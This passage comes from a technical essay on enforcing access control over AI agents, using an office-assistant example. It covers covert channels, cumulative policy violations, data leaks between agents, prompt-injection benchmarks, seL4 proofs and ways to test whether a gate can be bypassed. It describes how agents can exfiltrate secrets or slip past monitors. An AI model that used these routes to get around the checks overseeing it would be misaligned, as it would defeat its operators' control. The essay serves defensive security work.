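A choice among n distinguishable options carries at most log₂ n bits, and k such choices carry at most k × log₂ n. Sending a 128-bit key would take 43 choices among eight options, and the gate would correctly allow every choice.

The payment amount can carry more information. With 320 euros remaining, the assistant could pay a supplier any whole number of cents from 1 to 32,000, which can encode almost 15 bits (log₂ 32,000). If the payment has to match a purchase order, only one amount is possible, so the amount encodes 0 bits (log₂ 1). In Lampson's remedy, masking, the caller likewise determines everything that the confined program puts into a channel. He compared it to a purchase order, in which the customer states the price and the supplier may refuse the job. The assistant could still choose when to pay, so the firm would also have to fix a payment day.

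Covert channels are harder to close, because repairing faults does not remove them. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. In the earlier example of a joint spending limit, every refusal was correct, and Ben still learned from them what Ana had spent. Lampson suggested that the operating system could hide a program's behaviour by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. He accepted that this might use a lot of computing resources and offered a less demanding alternative, limiting how much information a channel can carry.

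He also required a confined program to remember nothing between calls, because otherwise it could collect data and hand it over the next time its owner called it. An assistant that keeps long-term notes breaks this rule.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies (2026)* gives the example of a file reader and a web client that each pass their own checks but together let an agent read an internal document and send it to an outside server. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow (2026)* calls this a cumulative violation, because a gate can detect it only by relating the request to earlier events.

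Whether such a leak breaks the correctness assumption depends on what Ana granted. Suppose she lets the assistant read a salary file to prepare a budget and also fill in order forms on a supplier's website. If her grant excludes sending salaries to suppliers, an access rule that judges each request alone is incorrect. But if she granted both permissions without considering the combination, the guarantee still holds even when the assistant sends the salaries to the supplier.

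To prevent this, the predicate has to depend on history, as it already does for Ana's running total. *Bounded Agents (2026)* keeps an ordered record of the types of action in each session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. The record stays outside the agent, so the model's output cannot reset it. Under the paper's theorem, no sequence of individually permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that, for each such outcome, the list of prohibited combinations includes at least one pair of actions the outcome requires. Somebody therefore has to think of every prohibited outcome in advance. A per-session record may also miss a combination spread over two sessions, for instance when the assistant saves salary figures in its notes on Monday and fills in the form on Tuesday.

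Bans on types of action are blunt too. A ban on filling in web forms after reading salaries would stop the assistant from ordering paper once it had prepared the budget. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* instead tracks lineage, the set of sources behind each item. If the agent makes z′ from the items z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The gate can then refuse a form that derives from the salary file and allow one that does not. But lineage has the same weakness as the labels on shared notes, because anything the model writes has to be marked as derived from every source in its context.

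Some rules cannot be enforced by monitoring a single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny (2026)* considers the rule that an agent's disclosures must not depend on information outside its declared purpose. Suppose the assistant tells a supplier to expect payment on Friday. It may have taken the date from the invoice or from a private note about the firm's cash. The message is the same either way, and only a second run with a different note would show the dependence. The paper concludes that a monitor that watches one run and never raises a false alarm cannot catch such a leak. Combinations of actions also break other rules often enough to matter. In one of the paper's tests, a live agent's individually permitted actions added up to a violation involving consent in 22 of 60 runs.

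### Keeping secrets out of the runtime

SecureClaw's executor carries out only the exact request that its policy engine approved. A second boundary restricts what the model can read, because a secret that the model has never read cannot influence its choices.

When the assistant opens a sensitive invoice, a trusted gateway keeps the original and returns a reference ID, an unpredictable string that stands for it. The assistant can save the ID in its notes, pass it to another agent or attach it to a proposed email. Only trusted components can exchange the ID for the document, and they first check who is using the ID, in which session and for which destination. Each ID expires at a set time and refers to one version of the document.

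Ma and Schmid prove that an attacker who controls the runtime and sees only these IDs learns only some harmless metadata about the values, unless the attacker guesses a valid ID. With q guesses and N valid IDs, the chance of success is at most qN/2¹²⁸. For a million guesses and a thousand IDs, that is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The proof assumes the mediation and field-marking conditions listed earlier for SecureClaw.

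#### The planning summary

An assistant that sees only IDs cannot tell which invoice is due first, so the gateway declassifies some of the data by adding a short summary. The summary keeps up to eight fields or items from each list or record, cuts text fields off at 512 characters, and replaces email addresses, account numbers and links with stand-in tokens. Fixed rules produce the summary, without a language model.

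Another theorem covers what this release costs. Suppose an attacker is trying to tell which of two sets of secret values the gateway holds. Let D be the summary rule, and let vᵢ and vᵢ′ be the two possible values at the i-th read. Then:

attacker's advantage ≤ Σᵢ Δ(D(vᵢ), D(vᵢ′)) + a negligible term for guessing IDs

Here Δ measures how far apart the two summaries are. Because D follows fixed rules, Δ is 0 when the summaries are identical and 1 when they differ. A single 1 in the sum makes the bound useless, because the attacker may then be able to tell the two values apart with certainty.

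Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place, and the two summaries differed for 35 of the pairs. The summaries always differed when the change was to a subject line, a payee's name or the opening text of a message, and never when it was to an ordinary account number or email address. The summary therefore hides identifiers much better than prose.

#### Two benchmarks, two boundaries

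The main comparison used GPT-4o mini throughout. It included Faramesh, which checks actions before they run but leaves raw data in the runtime. AgentLeak, one of the benchmarks, tests whether private data appears in the agent's final answer, in messages between agents or in shared memory.

| Measure | No defence | Faramesh | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench: attacks that succeeded, of 2,000 | 91.65% | 0% | 0% |
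| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded, of 629 | 31.48% | 22.89% | 0.64% |
| AgentLeak: attacked cases with any leak, of 496 | 93.95% | 93.95% | 3.23% |
| Leaks in the final answer | 33.47% | 33.47% | 3.02% |
| Leaks in messages between agents | 92.74% | 92.74% | 0.20% |
| Leaks in shared memory | 51.61% | 51.61% | 0% |

Faramesh stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench but made no difference on AgentLeak, because a gate on outside actions does not check messages between agents inside the runtime. But the 93.95% figure overstates the harm to someone like Ana, since a message between two agents that both work for her has not yet reached an outsider. The final answer does leave the runtime, and SecureClaw reduced leaks there from about a third of cases to 15 of 496. Its one other leak was in a message between agents.

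Ma and Schmid also wrote the adapters and policies for Faramesh, which may have affected Faramesh's results. The Agent Security Bench result held in full runs with four other models. The only AgentLeak check with another model covered 50 cases and found no leaks.

A small ablation tested the executor's checks and the reference IDs separately on 24 attacked AgentLeak cases. The complete system leaked nothing through messages or memory, and removing the executor's checks did not change that. Without the reference IDs, data leaked through messages in five cases and through memory in two, even though the executor was still checking every action. The difference in memory leaks is too small to mean much on its own. The reference IDs do nothing to stop a false payment, which the executor's checks have to prevent.

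The reading boundary depends heavily on marking the right fields. When Ma and Schmid made the system miss about 1% of protected fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked cases. When it missed 20%, they leaked in 85. Marking up to 20% of harmless fields as sensitive caused no leaks, and the agent still completed about 82% of tasks. An automatic detector found 99.22% of protected fields but missed at least one in 117 of 996 tasks. A firm that is unsure whether a field is sensitive should therefore mark it.

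### Tracing where each argument came from

Ana's assistant must use some untrusted values, such as the amount on an invoice. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records the origin of each argument separately and makes two checks just before a tool runs.

The first check uses a graph of how values passed from one call to the next. It looks for paths from untrusted text or protected data to an unsafe effect, then finds the lowest-weight set of links whose removal would cut every such path. Earlier calls have already happened, so PACE can remove only links that belong to the pending call, which in practice usually means blocking it. The second check compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. The model's text cannot widen these permissions.

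Li and colleagues prove that a chain of influence from a protected source cannot reach the pending unsafe effect, under these conditions:

- Every link in the chain appears in the graph before the call runs.
- Every relevant effect passes through PACE.
- The labels on sources and unsafe effects are complete.
- Each intervention really does break the link it is meant to break.
- The request, the records and the policy are still current when the call runs.

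A language model can easily violate the first condition by paraphrasing, translating or splitting up a secret, because the graph may then contain no link between the original and the new text. PACE searches for exact copies and some standard encodings, but it cannot recognise every restatement. Li and colleagues write of their two certificates that "neither establishes noninterference". They add that an observable refusal is itself a channel, and they prove no limit on the information it carries.

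The tested version also differs from the one the path theorem covers. Suppose the firm labels payments as unsafe effects. The amount of Ana's payment comes from an invoice, so the path check marks the call for blocking. The tested version can restore the call if the permission check accepts it. The payment then goes through, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

This version did well on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, tied for the lowest in 14 and lost in three. A search that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded on none of 30 targets outside the user's authority, compared with 21 of 30 for an undefended agent. With so few targets, the true success rate could be as high as 11.4%. The search did not test harmful goals within the user's authority, which are the hardest for a gate to stop.

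### Authority for the decision to act

An argument's origin does not explain why the model chose to act at all. A tool's name may come from a trusted list while a sentence in a malicious log persuades the model to pick it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, treats such a choice as untrusted, however respectable the name. The system, CXI for short, requires three kinds of authority for the same action:

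- **Fields.** Values such as the recipient or the approval status need a trusted source or a typed release, which is an untrusted value that trusted code has validated for one particular field.
- **Effects.** Content that the receiving system will interpret, such as a program change or a database command, needs approval of its exact effect.
- **Invocation.** Performing the action now, repeating it or including it in a batch needs a permission of its own, which the gate uses up before the action runs.

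For Ana, trusted code could check an account number from an invoice against the supplier list, then release the number into the payment's recipient field. That release would not mark the payment as approved or justify a second one. The assistant could still quote the invoice in an email to the bookkeeper as opaque data, meaning text that carries no authority. If another agent reads the email, CXI treats the quotation as untrusted again.

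With an open-weight model, whose internals the operator can control, CXI can generate a protected field from an input that leaves out the untrusted text. Hosting companies do not expose enough for a customer to verify this, so for hosted models the evidence covers only what the customer's own software sent to the model.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI in 400 episodes with coding agents and observed no unauthorised field, effect or invocation. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 episodes the system could not parse the model's output, and in 61 the proposed effect was unauthorised. The other 35 ended with an authorised action that did not accomplish the task, an example of Lampson's badly done job. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tasks are correct or that untrusted text has no influence anywhere in the model.

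### What stricter control costs

The guarantee permits wrong payments and slow leaks, but it limits the harm from wrong payments enough to be worthwhile. Ana can lose at most 500 euros, and the money can go only to suppliers the firm knows, who can return an overpayment.

It applies more strongly to secrets. A three-bit limit is strict for a long contract, but a single bit can reveal whether the firm intends to drop a supplier, and that disclosure can't be undone. Counting bits limits how much information can leave the firm but doesn't measure how much each bit matters.

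Stricter control of information flow would reduce both problems, but agents using current designs complete fewer tasks. The clearest example is CaMeL, which fixes its program before the agent reads any untrusted data. In Ma and Schmid's adaptation with GPT-4o mini, CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks, while an undefended agent completed 68. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed between 0% and 3.75% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, depending on the model, while undefended agents completed at least 63%. The designers of competing systems ran these tests, though the Kairos designers' comparison, described earlier, also showed a large loss.

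PACE's own ablation shows that the path check reduces task completion far more than the permission check does. On a subset of AgentDojo with one Qwen model, the undefended agent completed 76.8% of tasks, compared with 13.6% with the path check alone and 64.6% with the permission check alone. Both checks reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero. On a subset of AgentDyn, the agent completed no tasks with the path check alone. Much of the lost task completion returned only when the permission check could restore calls that the path check had blocked, and restoring those calls gives up the path guarantee.

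A better design might separate harmless from harmful influence more accurately, so these results do not prove that strict control must always have such large drawbacks. For now, the firm would do better to reserve strict control for a few facts whose disclosure would do lasting damage. The simplest way to protect those facts is to keep them out of any session that deals with outsiders. For example, the assistant can pay for stationery without knowing which supplier the firm plans to drop.

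## Finding out whether the assumptions hold in a running system

The guarantee protects Ana only if the three assumptions hold in the software that the firm has installed. The firm can look for evidence in several ways. A mathematical proof covers every behaviour of a precisely described system. An inventory of routes or a search of the source code can reveal missing checks. A test covers only the runs that somebody tried, but it is the only one of these methods that involves the installed system itself.

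### A proof that reaches the code

The best-developed proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel in which programs can refer to memory, threads and message channels only through capabilities. Its developers finished proving in 2009 that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, later added a proof about information flow that applies to all 8,830 lines of that code. Together with a proof from 2011, this establishes three properties:

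- **Integrity.** The capabilities of the running thread authorise every change to the system's state.
- **Authority confinement.** In suitable configurations, no thread's authority ever grows.
- **Confidentiality.** A program in one partition (a separate compartment for software) learns nothing about another partition except through the channels that the configuration declares.

The information-flow proof allows for an attacker who controls all ordinary software once the system has started, can make those programs work together, and knows the kernel's code and configuration.

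The firm could put the agent runtime in one seL4 partition and the gate in another, with a single channel between them, and let only the gate use the network card. The theorems would then support the claim that the channel to the gate is the runtime's only way out. They would not show that the payment rule is right, or that the gate keeps Ana's total separate from Ben's inside its own partition, because the kernel handles memory and messages, not suppliers and invoices.

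A proof about a model can leave a gap between the model and the program. David and colleagues' Lean proof covers a model with no program attached, and Khan connected SoundGate's model to its code by running both on the same operations. The seL4 developers proved the connection, which they call refinement. Let A be the abstract specification, C the code, s a starting state and a a sequence of steps. Let execution(X, s, a) be the set of observable states that X can reach from s by taking those steps. Refinement means that, for every s and a:

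execution(C, s, a) ⊆ execution(A, s, a)

The code can therefore do only what the specification allows. If no run of the specification contains an unauthorised change, no run of the code does either.

A refinement proof could have caught the crash fault from an earlier section. A model of the gate might treat making a payment and raising Ana's total as one step, but the program takes two. A crash between them produces an outcome the model doesn't allow, so the model doesn't include everything the program can do. The developers would discover this only if their description of how the code runs included crashes.

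Confidentiality does not always carry over from a specification to code. Suppose a specification lets the kernel answer a request with either 0 or 1. Code that picks the answer according to Ana's secret meets the specification but leaks the secret. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a definition of information-flow security that refinement preserves. They could then prove security for the specification, which they estimate took about a tenth of the effort of proving it directly for the C code. The correctness proof they relied on had taken about 25 person-years.

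Proofs about code may be getting easier to produce. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the compiled code behind Signal's message encryption in four weeks. Human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed, and the system proved that each faulty version was insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the work covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and built on earlier verification by Signal's own developers. A payment gate is small enough to be a plausible next candidate, but someone would still have to specify what it should permit.

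### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply, and the Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds requirements for the configuration. The main ones are:

| Assumption | What could violate it |
|---|---|
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct | A mistake in entering or leaving the kernel |
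| The hardware works as the formal model describes | Tampering, or a fault in the processor or memory |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | A missing check or a missing clean-up step |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state | An error before the proof begins to apply |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | A faulty driver that lets a network card overwrite the kernel |
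| Isolated programs have no write access to each other | A careless configuration |
| The hardware model includes every channel that can carry information (for confidentiality only) | Differences in timing |

The configuration needs particular care because seL4 starts with one program that holds all authority. That program creates the partitions, hands out capabilities and then has to remove itself. The information-flow theorem applies only after that. If the firm's set-up program gave the agent runtime a capability for the network card by mistake, the kernel would let the runtime use the card. The seL4 Foundation provides a verified program that sets up a system from a written description, but only for some configurations, and a person still has to write the description.

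Experience with seL4 suggests that these are the right places to look for faults. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code. Two of the flaws fixed in its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) also affected verified configurations, because they were in parts that the proofs assume to be correct. One was a missing check in cache maintenance that could crash the system. The other was that the kernel did not completely save a processor register when it switched between threads. For release 17.0.0, the developers audited more of the code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues.

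A firm must also check that it is running a verified configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* describes a defect that broke the isolation between subsystems, but only in certain unverified configurations. The proofs do not yet cover timing channels. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on a defence that divides caches between programs.

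### Counting paths

Most agent systems have no proofs like seL4's, and their developers usually argue for complete mediation by listing the paths and checking each one. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, did this for a gate inside the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS. The first version of the paper claimed that the gate mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system. Son then rebuilt the program that lists the paths and counted 59, of which 43 passed through the gate. The July 2026 revision withdraws the earlier claim.

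| Kind of path | Total | Passes the gate | Only reads metadata | Touches no governed resource | Reaches a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from unprivileged programs | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The six unchecked calls store and fetch data or send and receive messages. They need to be routed through the gate, which Son has scheduled for a later milestone. Son considers the other ten calls harmless, but that judgment needs to be justified for each call. Complete mediation includes reads of protected data, and metadata can be private. If Ben could list the names of Ana's files, he could learn a good deal from the name "letter ending printer contract" without opening the file.

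The gate covers 73% of all paths, or 88% (43 of 49) if the ten harmless ones are left out. Neither figure is the probability that the gate will stop an attack, because an attacker who knows about one unchecked path can use it every time. The guarantee requires all 49 paths that need a check to pass through the gate. Adding 1,000 well-guarded tools would raise the second figure to 99.4% (1,043 of 1,049), but the same six paths would still be open.

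The revised count is more useful than the original claim because it identifies the gaps, so somebody can close them. Its conclusion about the other paths still depends on the list being complete. Son's program enumerates direct, synchronous calls, but it does not cover kernel faults, timing leaks, or errors in the compiler that keeps sandboxed agents confined.

The gate can also wrongly allow or block requests that reach it, and closing the six open paths would not fix this. Son tested the gate, which relies partly on a language model's judgement, on 101 requests written for the test. It blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous requests and wrongly blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones.

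### Searching the source code for missing checks

Linux kernel developers faced the same problem with Linux Security Modules, the framework that Watson recommended over system-call wrappers. They had placed hooks, which are calls to the access check, throughout the kernel's source code by hand. A forgotten hook, like a forgotten tool wrapper, causes no error.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, looked for missing hooks without running the kernel. They used CQUAL, a tool that extends the type checking a compiler does. A compiler reports an error if a program supplies text where a function needs a number. Similarly, CQUAL can report an error if a function that performs a protected operation receives an object that no hook has authorised. The analysis follows every route through the code that the type system can track, including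 ones that users seldom trigger.

The analysis revealed several potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that one of them was exploitable. Later kernel releases included the fix. The analysis also produced more than 500 type errors at first, most of them false alarms. These were too many to check by hand, so the researchers added further analyses to remove the obvious false alarms.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger distinguish complete mediation, which requires that some hook runs before each protected operation, from complete authorisation, which requires that the right hooks run. For example, placing a hook that checks permission to read a file before an operation that writes to it satisfies complete mediation but not complete authorisation.

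The same researchers also monitored the kernel while it ran, in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002). This method can find faults only on the routes that the test programs use, but it produces fewer false alarms than the source-code analysis, and it supplied the list of required authorisations that the analysis needed. For the office assistant, a developer could mark the functions that contact the bank, send mail or open a connection, and search for routes to them that skip the gate. Such a search can miss calls, as Khan's did, so the firm would still need a sandbox to block unlisted routes.

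### No bypass in 10,000 trials

*Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model proposes actions, a separate authorisation layer issues signed, single-use tokens, and an execution layer performs only the actions that valid tokens cover. Xiang sent the prototype 10,000 hostile inputs of five kinds: prompt injections, attempts by the agent to raise its own permissions, malformed requests, reused tokens, and attempts to gain permissions by delegating to other agents. None led to an unauthorised action.

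As with the browser tests of Claude Opus 5, a sample without failures gives only an upper bound. If each trial independently has probability p of a bypass, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%

That rate is low for accidents but not for attacks. If it were exactly 0.03%, an attacker who sent another 10,000 inputs of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

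The bound also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 inputs were rewordings of 50 basic attacks, and all versions of each attack succeeded or failed together. The test would then amount to 50 trials, and the upper bound would be about 5.8%.

More importantly, the bound does not cover kinds of attack that Xiang left out. If each of the five kinds had 2,000 trials, the bound for each would be about 0.15%, but for a sixth kind with no trials it would be 100%. An attacker can choose the sixth kind or adapt each attempt to the last refusal. More trials of the original five kinds would not solve either problem.

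Xiang's proof that no action escapes authorisation assumes that the execution layer has no other way to dispatch an action. After the trials, Xiang describes this assumption as a "tested invariant". But the prototype dispatched its actions in a mock environment, and all five kinds of attack used interfaces its designer had provided. Such a test cannot reveal a forgotten network connection in a spreadsheet tool, for example, if the environment contains no such tool.

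A bypass rate of zero is evidence of complete mediation, but the firm needs other tests to find out whether its access rules are correct. In a separate result, 2.1% of attacks succeeded under a strict policy that allowed 12 combinations of resource, operation and scope, and 7.4% succeeded under a permissive policy that allowed 31. The bypass rate was zero under both policies and every executed action had a valid token, so the authorisation layer must have approved the successful attacks.

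### Testing Ana and Ben's assistant

The firm can test its own assistant in a copy of the system with a fake bank, a fake mail server and invented data. The tester should judge each result by what the fake bank and mail server receive and which files change, as Singh and Srinivasa did.

#### List the channels, then try each one

The tester makes one list of channels from the configuration and the tool descriptions. The tester then makes a second list from the operating system's record of every file, process and connection during a week of the assistant's ordinary work. Anything that appears only in the second list is a channel somebody forgot. The tester marks each entry as gated, blocked or harmless, and writes down why any entry marked harmless is safe.

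A short script inside the agent runtime then tries to send a harmless marker through every channel. Attempts through channels that should be blocked must fail, and attempts through gated channels must appear in the gate's log before anything reaches a server. A script is better than a language model for this test because a model might decline the request, which would leave the gate untested.

#### Remove one protection at a time

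With all protections switched on, the gate blocks the altered invoice's payment to the attacker's account. To find out whether the supplier list check caused the block, the tester switches off only that check and sends the same request. The payment should now reach the simulated bank. If it doesn't, either another protection stopped it or the test is faulty, and the original block doesn't show whether the supplier list check works.

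In Xiang's test, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against the complete system. The rate rose to 34.8% without the fixed authorisation rules, and to 28.7% without the check that compares the requested permissions with the stated task. Removing a layer can also show that it adds little. When Son switched off a filter for known attack phrases, the gate blocked 31 of the 37 dangerous requests instead of 30.

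If two protections can each stop a particular attack, removing only one makes no visible difference. The tester has to remove both, then restore each in turn.

#### Run the same task for both employees

The tester adds an invented supplier with a distinctive name, such as Marrowby Paper, to Ana's invoices and asks for a summary in her session. The tester then makes the same request, in the same words, in Ben's session. If "Marrowby" appears anywhere in what Ben's session receives, a cache, a memory or a search index is carrying data across the boundary. The tester repeats this in the opposite order and also tries to fetch Ana's notes directly by their identifiers, because MemClaw's check was inadequate on that path.

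A marker detects copied text but not subtler influence. To detect that, the tester saves the state of the whole system and runs Ben's task twice from the same starting point, once after Ana has worked and once without her. A scripted runtime should replace the model in both runs to rule out random differences. The tester then compares Ben's results, refusals, error messages and remaining limits. This would expose a leak like the one through the joint spending limit. The firm must either fix each difference or add it to its list of accepted exceptions. The tester then repeats the test with the two employees' roles swapped.

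#### Send requests that the gate must refuse

Someone other than the author of the rules should write these requests, after asking Ana and Ben what they meant to allow. Each request works best beside a similar one that the gate must accept, because a gate that refuses everything would otherwise pass. In these examples, Ana's session has already spent 180 euros:

| Must refuse | Must allow | Mistake that the pair can reveal |
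|---|---|---|
| Ana's session reads a file in /invoices/anabel | It reads a file in /invoices/ana | Comparing paths as plain text |
| A payment of 320.01 euros | A payment of 320 euros | A wrong limit or comparison sign |
| 300 euros, after a payment of 240 | The first payment of 240 euros | Checking each payment without the total |
| Ben's session presents Ana's capability | Ana's session presents it | Accepting a token from anybody who holds it |
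| A second use of an approval | The first use | Failing to record used approvals |
| Mail to the outside auditor's mailbox on the firm's domain | Mail to Ben | Treating everyone on the domain as staff |

The script should send these requests straight to the gate and set every field itself. If the firm also uses a solver such as Z3, it can check the limits it states for the solver against the pairs, which are examples that Ana can understand.

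#### Repeat when a tool is added

If the firm now adds a calendar, the earlier results are out of date for all three assumptions. An invitation can carry text to an outside address, so the calendar is a new channel. Ana and Ben may see each other's appointments, so the calendar also creates new shared state. The rule that keeps mail within the firm doesn't cover invitations.

The firm can automate the tests and leave a new tool disconnected until it has an entry in the channel list, a two-employee test and at least one request that the gate must refuse. Updates to existing tools need the same treatment, because a new version of a spreadsheet program can add a network connection.
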